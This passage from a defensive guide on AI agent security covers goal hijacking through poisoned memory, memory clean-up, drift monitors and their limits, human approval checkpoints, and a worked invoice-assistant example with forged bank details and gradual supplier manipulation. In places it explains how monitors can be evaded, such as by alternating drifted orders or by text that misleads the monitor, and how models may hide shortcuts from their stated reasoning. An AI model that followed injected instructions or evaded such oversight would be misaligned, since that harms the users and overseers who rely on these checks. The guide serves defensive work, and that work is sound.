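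One of their rules is poorly suited to goal hijacking because it leaves an unsupported memory in use unless that memory repeats a specific detail from the bad memory, such as a number or date. "Harlow is reliable for urgent orders" might contain no such detail and stay in use. Against a slow attack, it is safer to withdraw too many memories and restore them as someone checks them.

An agent can also try to clean its own memory. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they removed it and kept all the required legitimate memory in only 56.1%. The success rate depended heavily on the surrounding software. With the same model and type of memory system, it was 93.3% in one agent program and 24.0% in another. A team should rehearse the clean-up on its own complete system before it needs one.

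Source labels make it much easier to remove planted items from an agent's memory. When Motwani withdrew the documents containing planted items, none of those items remained in labelled memories. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the ones the agent had saved remained. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven clean-up procedures and found that deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, while searching for suspicious content worked little better than doing nothing. No automatic procedure could remove an instruction embedded in a legitimate memory without also deleting the useful fact, so a person has to edit those memories.

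The team could instead restore a copy of the memory from before the attack. This works well if someone notices the attack within a day or two. Restoring September's copy in March would erase months of legitimate notes, although the team could add back the user's own statements and facts from company records.

Repairing the memory doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that records which reversible actions still need compensating and logs the rest as irreversible, but the system doesn't undo any actions itself. For the purchasing agent, someone would need to list every order since October, cancel any standing orders, and warn other agents or colleagues who received its recommendations.

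### How much to forget

Remembering less can help even when nobody is attacking. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly condensed their past work into general lessons. The agents' performance improved briefly or levelled off, then declined, sometimes below what the same agents achieved with no memory. The condensing appears to be the cause, because the underlying experience was the same throughout. An agent should therefore keep the original records with their sources and dates, and make any new summary from those instead of from the previous summary.

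Expiry dates can also leave the agent without details it needs. In Motwani's test, untrusted memories expired after 20 sessions, and with enforcement on, between 1% and 7% of requests needed a detail that had expired or that the agent had never saved. A single limit for all memories is too crude. The purchasing agent might keep a quote until the date the supplier gave and a delivery estimate until the goods arrive. It doesn't need to remember bank details, because it can look them up in the supplier records each time.

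Looking facts up also protects against false memories. When Kwon gave three models access to a reliable staff directory, none of them granted Alice access she shouldn't have had, even though the poisoned memory was still there. The purchasing agent could likewise calculate each supplier's punctuality from the company's delivery records and ignore what suppliers say about themselves. The user's preferences, such as a dislike of Friday deliveries, may not be recorded anywhere else, so they are worth remembering, as long as the software saves them only from messages the user wrote.

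## Auditing the agent for drift

An agent can pass every check on its memories and its individual actions and still come to favour one supplier. Detecting this requires comparing what the agent does with what its owner originally asked for. This audit can run while the agent works or afterwards on its log.

### What to compare, and with what

| What the audit compares | Example for the purchasing agent | Main weakness |
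|---|---|---|
| Actions | The share of orders that went to the cheapest suitable offer | It takes many orders to show a pattern |
| Plans | Whether each plan still includes a price comparison | The agent may carry out a good plan badly |
| Stated reasons | The reason it gives for choosing a supplier | The stated reason may not be the real one |
| Decisions on fixed test cases | Which offer it picks today from last year's quotes | The cases cover only what someone thought to test |

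Fixed test cases are useful for detecting slow drift because the inputs never change. The team could save 20 old sets of supplier quotes with the right choice for each. Every month, the team would give them to a copy of the agent that has the current notes but can't place orders or save anything. If the copy chooses differently from a fresh agent without notes, the notes are the likely cause. The team can also swap the suppliers' names on two offers. If the agent's choice follows the name instead of the price, the agent is biased towards that supplier.

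All these comparisons need a baseline that the agent can't change. Suppose the favoured supplier's share of orders is 20% in September and rises by five percentage points a month, and the audit raises an alarm at a change of ten points. Comparing each month with the one before would never raise an alarm, even though the share reaches 50% by March, while comparing each month with September would raise one in November. The agent's own summary of its goal is an equally poor baseline because it drifts with the agent, so the audit should use the master file that holds the agent's written purpose.

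*Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes measuring drift in financial institutions' agents against a fixed baseline. The method converts the agent's written reasoning from a set of approved runs into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and averages them to form the baseline. The drift score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the baseline and the average of the agent's recent runs, so it is 0 when the two point in the same direction. For the riskiest agents, the baseline needs at least 500 runs, and people must have judged at least 10% of the reasoning acceptable. If the provider releases a new version of the underlying model, the agent stops until the team has built a new baseline.

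The alarm threshold has to account for the size of each sample. In a simulation, researchers first set it by splitting the 500 approved runs in half and measuring how much the halves differed. The monitor flagged about 90% of normal high-risk agents because it averaged 100 recent runs, and that average is noisier than one from 250. With matching sample sizes, it passed all ten normal agents and flagged all seven that had drifted. However, the vectors were artificial and the drift was at least three times the threshold, so the test is weak evidence that the monitor would detect subtle drift.

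### Comparing each step with the request

Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation describes a monitor that uses a second language model as the auditor:

1. The software takes the user's objective from the first prompt.
2. As the agent works, the auditor reads the objective and the whole run so far, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls.
3. Guided by a few worked examples in its own prompt, the auditor judges whether the agent is still pursuing the objective.
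4. If it finds a departure, the software stops the agent.

Reading the whole run helps the auditor catch steps that look harmless alone. On a private Meta dataset, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks and raised false alarms 2.5% of the time, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Cybersecurity for Agents*. Its parent toolkit, LlamaFirewall, cut attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.7%, but the toolkit also includes an input filter, so AlignmentCheck may not account for the whole drop. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) calls the alignment checks "still experimental". Because the auditor takes the objective from the current prompt, it can't detect that the agent handled the same request differently months earlier.

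*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that checks individual instructions. A language model lists the tasks in the user's request, then extracts every instruction from the agent's messages and from tool results. The model scores how much each instruction contributes to each of the user's tasks, from 0 to 1, and the software adds up each instruction's scores. If the total is 0, the shield treats the instruction as misaligned, blocks any tool call based on it, explains the problem to the agent and repeats the user's goals.

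On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested from 47.69% to 2.07%. The agent also completed more of its users' tasks under attack (69.79%, up from 50.08%), because the shield corrects the agent and lets it continue.

The threshold of zero makes Task Shield lenient. If the user asks for printer paper, the shield catches an instruction to forward the inbox because it contributes nothing to that task. But it passes an instruction to buy the paper from a particular supplier, because that does contribute. In goal hijacking, the agent often does the requested task in a way that benefits someone else.

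### Rerunning the agent without the request

A hijacked agent follows the planted instruction whatever the user asked for. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turn this into a test:

1. The agent proposes its next tool call as usual, and the software holds it back.
2. The software gives the same model all the tool results so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
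3. It adds any tool calls that the model proposes in this masked run to a list.
4. It compares the agent's real call with every call on the list, and stops the agent if any two are similar enough.

Suppose the user wants a summary of a supplier's email that contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox. The masked run proposes forwarding it. If the real agent proposes the same, the calls match and the software stops the agent. If the real agent ignores the instruction, no calls match and the work continues. The list keeps calls from earlier steps because an agent may finish the user's task before it starts the attacker's.

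MELON compares only the tool calls from two runs, not the text around them. Comparing whole responses instead raised the success rate of the strongest attack from 0.95% to 17.33%, because a hijacked agent may make the same call in both runs but word its reply differently.

Across four types of attack on GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. It roughly doubled the number of model calls, and the agent completed 68.04% of ordinary tasks, down from 80.41%. Combining MELON with repeating the user's request to the agent raised task completion to 76.29%, with 0.32% of attacks succeeding.

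MELON wrongly flagged nine (9.28%) of the harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these as real security risks. That is reasonable if strangers can edit the page, but a user who wrote the list would find that the agent doesn't work.

The MELON paper also examines 66 attacks that the defense missed. In 48, the harm was in the agent's reply, such as advice to make an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to compare. In ten, the agent already had information that the masked run went to fetch again. In the other eight, the model invented either the information or a tool.

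The claim that MELON is provable rests on an extended version that averages results over many different neutral requests. With *n* requests, an alarm threshold θ and an average similarity μ for harmless actions, the chance of a false alarm is at most exp(−2*n*(θ − μ)²). For 100 requests, a threshold of 0.5 and an average similarity of 0.3, the bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. A similar formula bounds the chance of missing an attack. Both formulas assume that the reruns err independently, which is doubtful when the same model produces them all. The second also assumes that hijacked actions score above the threshold on average, which a capable attacker would try to prevent.

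MELON is poorly suited to detecting slow drift. The purchasing agent places orders because its user asked for them, and its favouritism affects only the choice of supplier. A masked run without the user's request is therefore unlikely to produce the same order.

*Get my drift?* (2024) describes an older method that uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The method records them after the model reads the user's task and again after it also reads the outside data. A small classifier, trained on clean and poisoned examples, then predicts from the difference whether the data contained another task. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have. It also detects a shift only within a single reading, so it can't show whether the agent's behaviour has changed over several months.

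### Finding the step where a run went wrong

An alarm is more useful if it shows where the trouble began. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, released a dataset in September 2026 for training and testing monitors that can do this. It contains 12,536 artificial runs, with a label on each of their 71,024 steps. In one run, a user asks to apply for a loan and check the fees:

1. The agent checks the customer's credit score (benign).
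2. It checks the account balance (benign).
3. It looks up the fees, and the result includes a false policy about sending sensitive information to an outside address (injection point).
4. It adds that address as a beneficiary (hijacked).

The fourth label marks a step where the agent saw an injected instruction and refused it. The dataset also includes 1,500 legitimate runs that look suspicious, such as one where a colleague asks for a document to be sent to the company's own audit address. A language model that reviewed the dataset rejected 1,494 of these runs, often because they contained "suspicious content". A monitor that reacted the same way would block much legitimate work.

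*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trains a small detector on this data. The detector converts each step into a vector and adds four facts about the step's recipients and links, such as whether an email address is outside the user's known contacts. A model with fewer than two million parameters then processes the whole sequence, predicts whether an attack succeeded and labels every step. The table compares the detector with a simple classifier that counts features such as suspicious keywords and outside recipients.

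| Type of hijacked run | Caught by simple classifier | Caught by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Every step after the injection served the attacker | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| One or two steps did, then the agent recovered | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| One step did, after a delay | 17.1% | 93.2% |

DriftNet caught 763 of 775 attacks and identified the exact injection point in 98.7% of them. It flagged 8 of 525 ordinary runs, 6 of 204 suspicious-looking ones and none of the 218 in which the agent resisted an attack.

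These results may not carry over to real agents. One model generated all the runs, and it often reused the same fictional user within a category. Guessing the category from the user's name, by looking up where that user usually appeared, was right 86.9% of the time, so DriftNet may have learned some of the names. That wouldn't explain how well it locates the injection within a run. However, no run had more than 11 steps, and no attacker tried to evade the detector.

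In 11 of the 12 missed attacks, the harmful steps were internal operations, such as freezing a card or moving an email, with no outside recipient to raise suspicion. A hijacked agent's order to an approved supplier would look just as ordinary.

### Adding up small deviations

Most of these monitors judge one step or one run at a time, and slow drift may never produce a step that is bad enough to trigger them. A cumulative sum, a standard method from industrial quality control, adds up small deviations instead:

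S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the monitor's score for step t, and k is an allowance subtracted at every step so that scores from normal behaviour don't build up. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if a normal order scores 0.10 and an order that favours one supplier scores 0.25, a per-step alarm set at 0.50 never sounds.

The allowance is now 0.175, halfway between the two scores, and the cumulative alarm is set at 0.60. A normal order would change the sum by 0.10 − 0.175 = −0.075, so the sum stays at zero. Each drifted order adds 0.25 − 0.175 = 0.075, so the sum reaches 0.60 after eight drifted orders and the alarm sounds at step 8.

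A moving average can miss an agent that strays slightly at every step. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent during a run for repeated calls, neglected corrections and actions that stray from its goal. It flags straying at a lower score for riskier actions: 0.35 for destructive ones, 0.55 for gathering information and 0.50 for the rest. To avoid reacting to a single exploratory step, it smooths recent scores with a moving average. But if every score is 0.25, the average stays at 0.25 and never reaches any of these thresholds.

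The software has to store the cumulative sum outside the agent and carry it from one session to the next. If each session contained five orders and the sum restarted at zero, it would never exceed 0.375. An attacker who knows the method can also alternate drifted and normal orders, since one normal order cancels one drifted order. Keeping separate sums for different kinds of decision would help, because if only urgent orders drift, a sum that covers urgent orders alone still rises. The sum doesn't detect drift that scores below the allowance, so the fixed test cases remain necessary.

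### How many alarms are real

Like the input filter described earlier, a monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are hijacked. If the monitor catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other actions, it raises about 109 alarms, of which only 9, or 8%, are real.

The same calculation for two of the detectors, using their published rates and assuming 10 hijacked runs in 10,000, gives:

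| Detector | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Genuine alarms | All alarms | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck | 83% | 2.5% | about 8 | about 258 | 3% |
| DriftNet | 98.5% | 1.5% | about 10 | about 162 | 6% |

In DriftNet's own test, 98.2% of alarms were genuine because 45% of the test runs were successful attacks. A designer should ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary work and recalculate the share of genuine alarms using a realistic attack rate. For half the alarms to be genuine in the first example, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about 0.09% of normal actions.

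A second check can make the workload manageable. If it confirmed 90% of the real alarms in the first example and only 5% of the false ones, about 8 of the remaining 13 alarms would be real. It would help less if the same wording misled both monitors, so the second check should use different evidence, such as payment records.

The response can also depend on the size of the deviation. Under Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's rules, a drift score up to 1.5 times the threshold sends a sample of recent reasoning to a person while the agent keeps working. A higher score, or a smaller one that persists for too long, takes the agent offline.

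### When the goal changes legitimately

A user may have good reasons to change what the agent does. If a flood closes two suppliers' warehouses, most orders should go to the third, and an audit against September's figures will raise an alarm. The manager should record the change in the master file with a start date, an end date and a reason, so that the audit can compare each order with the version in force when it was placed. A change recorded only in the agent's own notes should count as drift.

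*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system that checks each action against the original request and everything the agent has done in the session. When the context is incomplete or contradictory, the system can defer the action instead of allowing or refusing it. For example, an agent might try to replace a set of passwords outside the usual maintenance window. That could be a legitimate response to an emergency, so the system would defer the action until it had more information. The paper does not test how well such a system would work.

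### What a monitor reads

A monitor that reads the whole run also reads the attacker's text, so AlignmentCheck and Task Shield share a weakness with input filters that use a language model. A hidden message might lead the monitor to treat the new account as approved by head office.

Xiang and colleagues give their judging model only the written purpose and structured facts. This reduces this risk, but a monitor limited in this way may lack the context to recognise a legitimate exception. For the purchasing agent, the safest audit is a simple calculation from company records, such as how often the agent passed over a cheaper offer, because suppliers' arguments are not an input to it.

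Reading the agent's written reasoning provides information that its actions alone don't. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of a credit agent that keeps approving 73% of applications but starts doing so for different reasons. An attacker could exploit this shift, and a monitor that counts approvals would not detect it.

But the written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its decision. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj cite research showing that models can be influenced by things they never mention, and they treat a change in the reasoning as grounds for review, not as proof of drift. Behaviour can also change while the written reasoning stays the same. The purchasing agent might keep writing that it chose "the best value" long after it stopped comparing prices.

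Training can make an agent's stated reasoning less reliable as evidence of drift. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. A monitor that reads only the reasoning can't distinguish the two. Developers should therefore avoid penalising what the model writes in its reasoning, and an audit should check every stated reason against the log. For example, if the agent writes that it compared three quotes, the log should show that it opened all three.

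### What to do after an alarm

The software should first pause the agent before it next changes something or sends something out. It should also cancel any queued actions and save a copy of the log, notes and settings as evidence. Errico calls for tamper-evident records of each action, its context, the decision to allow or block it and the outcome, so investigators can reconstruct what happened.

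The investigators then look for the step where the trouble began, which may be well before the alarm. In the failed banking tasks that Zhao and colleagues analysed for AgentTether, the first mistaken action came a median of four required steps before the end of the run, and as many as 26. For a slow hijack, investigators have to search back through earlier sessions to find the first suspicious note.

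Next, the team restores the agent's state from before that point and removes whatever derives from the suspect material, as in the memory repairs described earlier. It can then test its explanation by giving a copy of the agent the original goal and the recorded tool results, without the suspect note or message and without access to live tools. If the copy returns to comparing prices, the removed material probably caused the drift. If it still favours the same supplier, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in another note or a model update. The team should replay the case several times with and without the material, because a model can make different choices from the same input. If the copy requests something that the original run never fetched, the team needs a simulated tool to supply it.

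Explaining the mistake to the agent and letting it carry on is less reliable. In 173 reruns, AgentTether gave the agent a diagnosis and instructions at the start. At first 99% of the runs complied, but only 71% followed every instruction through step 5, and fewer than half did through step 13. With reminders during the run, AgentTether repaired 85 of 123 failed tasks, compared with 74 with guidance only at the start and 53 when the agent simply tried again. These failures were ordinary mistakes with no attacker involved. After an attack, hostile text still in the context could counteract a correction, so the agent should resume in a new session from the restored state.

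## Deciding when a person must approve

A human checkpoint is a point, set in advance, where the agent stops and waits for a person to decide. An audit alarm, by contrast, brings in a person only once something looks wrong. Checkpoints use up people's attention, so the designer has to choose which decisions warrant one.

### What only a person can settle

Xiang and colleagues consider ambiguity a more fundamental reason for a checkpoint than risk, the usual reason, because even a perfect model could not resolve ambiguity alone. Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch and summarise all urgent emails. "Urgent" might mean any message with a deadline in the next 24 hours, or only messages with a particular label, and the agent cannot tell from the inbox which the user meant. If it guesses from the wording of the emails, anyone can get a message into the summary by writing "urgent" in the subject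 line.

In another of their examples, the task conflicts with a rule. A developer asks a coding agent to investigate a new bug report and propose a fix. The report's steps for reproducing the bug include downloading and running a script. Running it would serve the task, but the script could also steal passwords or alter the code, and the company may forbid running untrusted code from the internet without approval. Software can enforce the rule by stopping the agent, but someone still has to decide whether to make an exception for this bug or reproduce it some other way, such as on a disposable machine.

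Agents often make such choices without asking. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes people supervising agents that operate a screen. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but participants were frustrated when it chose among several valid options without consulting them. For the purchasing agent, choosing an offer matters more than placing the order. A manager who confirms an order for paper sees a real supplier and a plausible price, but not the two cheaper offers the agent passed over.

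### Choosing the checkpoints

For the purchasing agent, a reasonable starting point would be:

| Decision | When to ask | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| What a vague request means | Before the agent starts | The person who made the request |
| An unusually large payment, or an order nobody can cancel | Immediately before the action | The budget holder |
| Sending private data outside the company | Immediately before the action | The person responsible for the data |
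| A change to the goal, the policy or a memory that can authorise actions | Separately from the task | The owner named in the master file |
| A reversible action within the limits | Never, but the software logs it | Nobody |

The person who started the task shouldn't make every decision. A clerk can explain what "urgent" means, but if the clerk can also approve a new rule about quotes, a supplier could change company policy by persuading the clerk. Whoever decides also needs the means to check what they are approving. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

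Irreversible actions need approval beforehand. Asking afterwards only notifies the person and gives them no control, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. Designers can also make fewer actions irreversible, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and recycle bins for this. The agent can continue other work while it waits for an answer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that software pause only the steps that depend on the pending action, then recheck them against current conditions once the person has answered.

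A checkpoint can let a person do more than approve or reject an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who can change its parameters or add context. Operator has a "watch mode", which requires the user to actively supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as email. Watching an agent work is difficult. Eight participants in the screen-agent study described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

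The agent can usually ask what the user wants at the start. Xiang and colleagues compare it to a new assistant, who asks many questions at first and fewer as they learn their employer's preferences. But early questions can't cover what the agent discovers later, such as the script in the bug report.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats deciding when a user should check a long task as a scheduling problem. Its model adds up the time the user spends checking a result, tracing an error to the step that caused it and waiting for the agent to redo the work, with these times weighted by each step's chance of failure. In one five-step example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the rest 85% to 90%. Once the user has verified step 1, the model schedules checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. In a study with 48 participants, 81% preferred intermediate checks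 to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time with intermediate checks.

This schedule saves time but isn't a security measure. A slow attacker benefits from the model's assumptions that right and wrong results are clearly different and that all earlier steps are correct once the user has verified the latest one.

People may examine a whole plan more critically than a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, since a developer may want a different design. Approval covers only the plan the person saw. If the agent changes course after reading a web page, the software should ask for approval again.

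### What a useful request shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a request that looks harmless but isn't. A user asks an agent to check the supplier invoices and send only the totals to the company's outside auditor. An instruction planted in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all fine, but the request doesn't show what went into the file.

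The approval interface shows the user's original restriction word for word, next to the exact tool, file and recipient. A statement above the approval buttons connects the pending action to its history: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. Each part of the statement links to a recorded event, and the interface shows missing evidence as a gap. A monitor outside the agent keeps these records without relying on the agent's account of what it did.

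The researchers tested four versions on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests violated the user's instructions.

| What the person saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
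| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from organising them could be due to chance, since the 95% credible interval for the difference ran from 19.7 points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more. The better requests took about twice as long to answer as the short description, so they are practical only if people receive few of them.

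A request to pay a supplier should show the amount and the account, where each came from, and the user's instruction that the payment serves. "Account number from an email received on 3 May; differs from the supplier register" is more useful than "Pay Harlow Paper?" The provenance labels described earlier can supply this information. The agent's explanation shouldn't count as evidence, because an attacker who controls the agent can use it to mislead the approver. OpenAI's Safe Url similarly shows users the exact information the agent is about to send.

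When coding agents ask for approval, they often show only a command, which may reveal little about its effect. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the approval request was uninformative, and in 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically.

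More evidence can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an agent's work increased users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suspect the cause was the display's green checkmarks, some of which marked unmet requirements as met. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. An approval request should therefore also list what nobody has checked.

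### How approval wears out

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 figures. Most requests are harmless, so these rates alone prove little, and a better test is whether people refuse harmful ones.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, with rates of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Developers protecting their own projects might do better than testers in a test environment, but that difference doesn't explain why the testers did so much worse later in a session.

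Developers partly recognise the problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which suggests that people save their attention for requests that seem to matter.

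Bad approvals also have causes other than fatigue. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action, a second decided only on those a model referred to them, and a third first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

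The first group saw every action and had only 18 decisions to make, yet it blocked just 59.6% of the unrequested actions. The second group blocked 53.9%, and the third, which used standing rules, about 40%. The third group did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. Many of the unrequested actions looked helpful. For example, 30 of the 34 people in the first group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

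### Automating the routine approvals

Anthropic's Claude Code has used an automated check by default on several plans since August 2026. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without this check. For most other actions, a separate model checks whether the user authorised them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so the agent can't influence the check by justifying an action, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

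In the test with paid testers, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943 (89.6%). When commands are this obviously dangerous, also asking a tired person to approve them adds almost nothing.

The check does less well when the danger depends on what the user meant. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, Anthropic found that the check missed 17%. In most of the misses examined, the model recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Xiang and colleagues would refer this kind of ambiguity to a person. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the feature, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production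 systems themselves.

### Reviewing the goal and the accumulated changes

Approving one step at a time offers little protection against goal hijacking. The purchasing agent's manager could approve the October note about punctual deliveries, the December note about urgent orders and the February note about repeat purchases. Each request covers one small change to the current state, which already includes the earlier changes. Nobody asks the manager whether one supplier should get most of the orders without a price comparison.

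Hossain and colleagues measured a version of this problem in short runs, where agents could take at most 15 actions. When they removed their monitor's record of earlier steps, the share of history-dependent violations it detected fell from 86.2% to 20.0%. None of these user studies followed an agent for months, so the case for periodic review rests on reasoning rather than a trial.

Permissions can accumulate, as notes can. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created standing permissions for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. If the manager refuses an order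 because the agent skipped the quotes, the agent shouldn't be free to try again with a smaller order.

A periodic review puts the small changes back together. On a fixed date, the manager could receive a page drawn from company records, with:

- the master file as it stood at the last full review, beside the current version
- every exception, standing permission and action-guiding memory added since then, with its source
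- spending by supplier, and how often the agent passed over a cheaper offer
- requests that people refused, and what the agent did next

The manager then decides whether to approve the total change as if it were a single new request. Permissions that the manager doesn't renew should expire, so that a missed review leaves the agent with less authority. It also helps if the reviewer did not approve the individual steps and has no reason to defend them.

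Some events should trigger a manual review between scheduled ones. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests that the software coordinating an agent's work start a review when it detects unusual behaviour or accumulating cost. The purchasing team could also require one after every ten changes to the agent's memory or permissions, since an attacker might otherwise complete a whole campaign between two scheduled reviews.

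### Fewer checkpoints or full supervision

Yan's results partly support full supervision, because the people who saw every action blocked the most. But they saw only 18 requests, and more than a third of those were bad. A coding agent can produce hundreds of requests in a session, nearly all of them harmless, and Anthropic's testers paid less attention under those conditions.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage outlasts the session because extended use of automation weakens the skills and awareness that a good overseer needs. A purchasing manager who never compares quotes may lose the sense of what paper should cost. They recommend adding deliberate friction at important points, rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and having them regularly practise the underlying skill. This is a position paper, and much of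 its evidence comes from older forms of automation, but the remedies are a small burden compared with the harm from a bad approval.

Fewer, better approval checkpoints are the stronger design, provided that hard limits and automated checks cover the actions nobody reviews. Removing approval prompts without adding those limits only removes a weak protection. Keeping the prompts can be worse, however, if a team gives the agent wider access because "a person approves everything". This is one way to create what the Frontier Model Forum calls the "illusion of oversight".

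A team can test its own checkpoints as Anthropic did, by having the software occasionally replace a real request with a harmless test request that the approver should refuse, and counting how many of these are approved. If most are, the team should set the agent's limits as though the checkpoint did not exist.

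## Combining the measures: an invoice assistant worked through

A designer has to combine these measures in one system, where some interfere with others. An assistant that pays suppliers is a good example because it reads strangers' text and moves money. OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) describes a practice system for defenders that includes similar work. The company, suppliers and figures below are illustrative, except where a study is named.

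### The assistant and the two attacks

The assistant reads supplier emails and pays 400 invoices a month over 20 working days, or 20 a day. It handles each invoice in a separate session:

1. A quarantined model copies the supplier's name, invoice number, order number, total and account number into a form.
2. Ordinary code finds the order in the purchasing system. It allows up to 5% extra for delivery charges and returns any invoice above that to the supplier.
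3. The code compares the account number with the supplier register, which the assistant can read but not change.
4. If the account matches and the total is no more than £1,500, the payment system pays the invoice, up to £10,000 a day in total. Otherwise, the payment waits for a person.
5. If something else goes wrong, such as a missing order number, a planning model proposes what to do next.

The assistant also saves notes on suppliers' habits. It has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so its safety depends on the checks in steps 2 to 4.

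One attacker sends a £1,200 invoice that appears to come from Harlow Paper. The invoice contains a claim that Harlow has changed banks and an instruction for the assistant to update the register and pay the new account.

The other attacker is a real supplier, Calder Tools. In the first week, Calder says that the buyer has agreed to a surcharge. In the third, it writes that changes to its invoices are always agreed in advance. By the sixth, it is raising its prices and citing a "standing approval", which it hopes the assistant has recorded in its notes.

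| Measure | Harlow's forged bank details | Calder's "pre-approved" changes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose and few tools | The assistant can't edit the register, so the false account can't become permanent. | The assistant has no authority to agree to charges, whatever Calder writes. |
| Payment limit and daily cap | They limit the loss if the account check fails. | They limit each day's loss, but small overcharges can continue for months. |
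| Trained resistance and input filter | They stop many crude instructions but may miss an ordinary-looking notice of new bank details. | They do little, because the messages make claims and give few instructions. |
| Fixed plan | The invoice can't add a step, but it can supply a false account number. | Every run includes the order check, as long as saved notes can't change the plan. |
| Data labels and payment check | The untrusted account number doesn't match the register, so the software holds the payment. | The software returns invoices more than 5% above the order. Smaller overcharges pass. |
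| Limited memory | The false account can't reappear when the next invoice arrives. | The assistant has nowhere to save a "standing approval". |
| Drift audit | It finds a wrong payment only after the money has gone. | It adds up small overcharges and reveals the pattern. |
| Human approval | A person calls Harlow on the number in the register and learns that the change is false. | The buyer can reject the charge. Calling Calder would only confirm it. |

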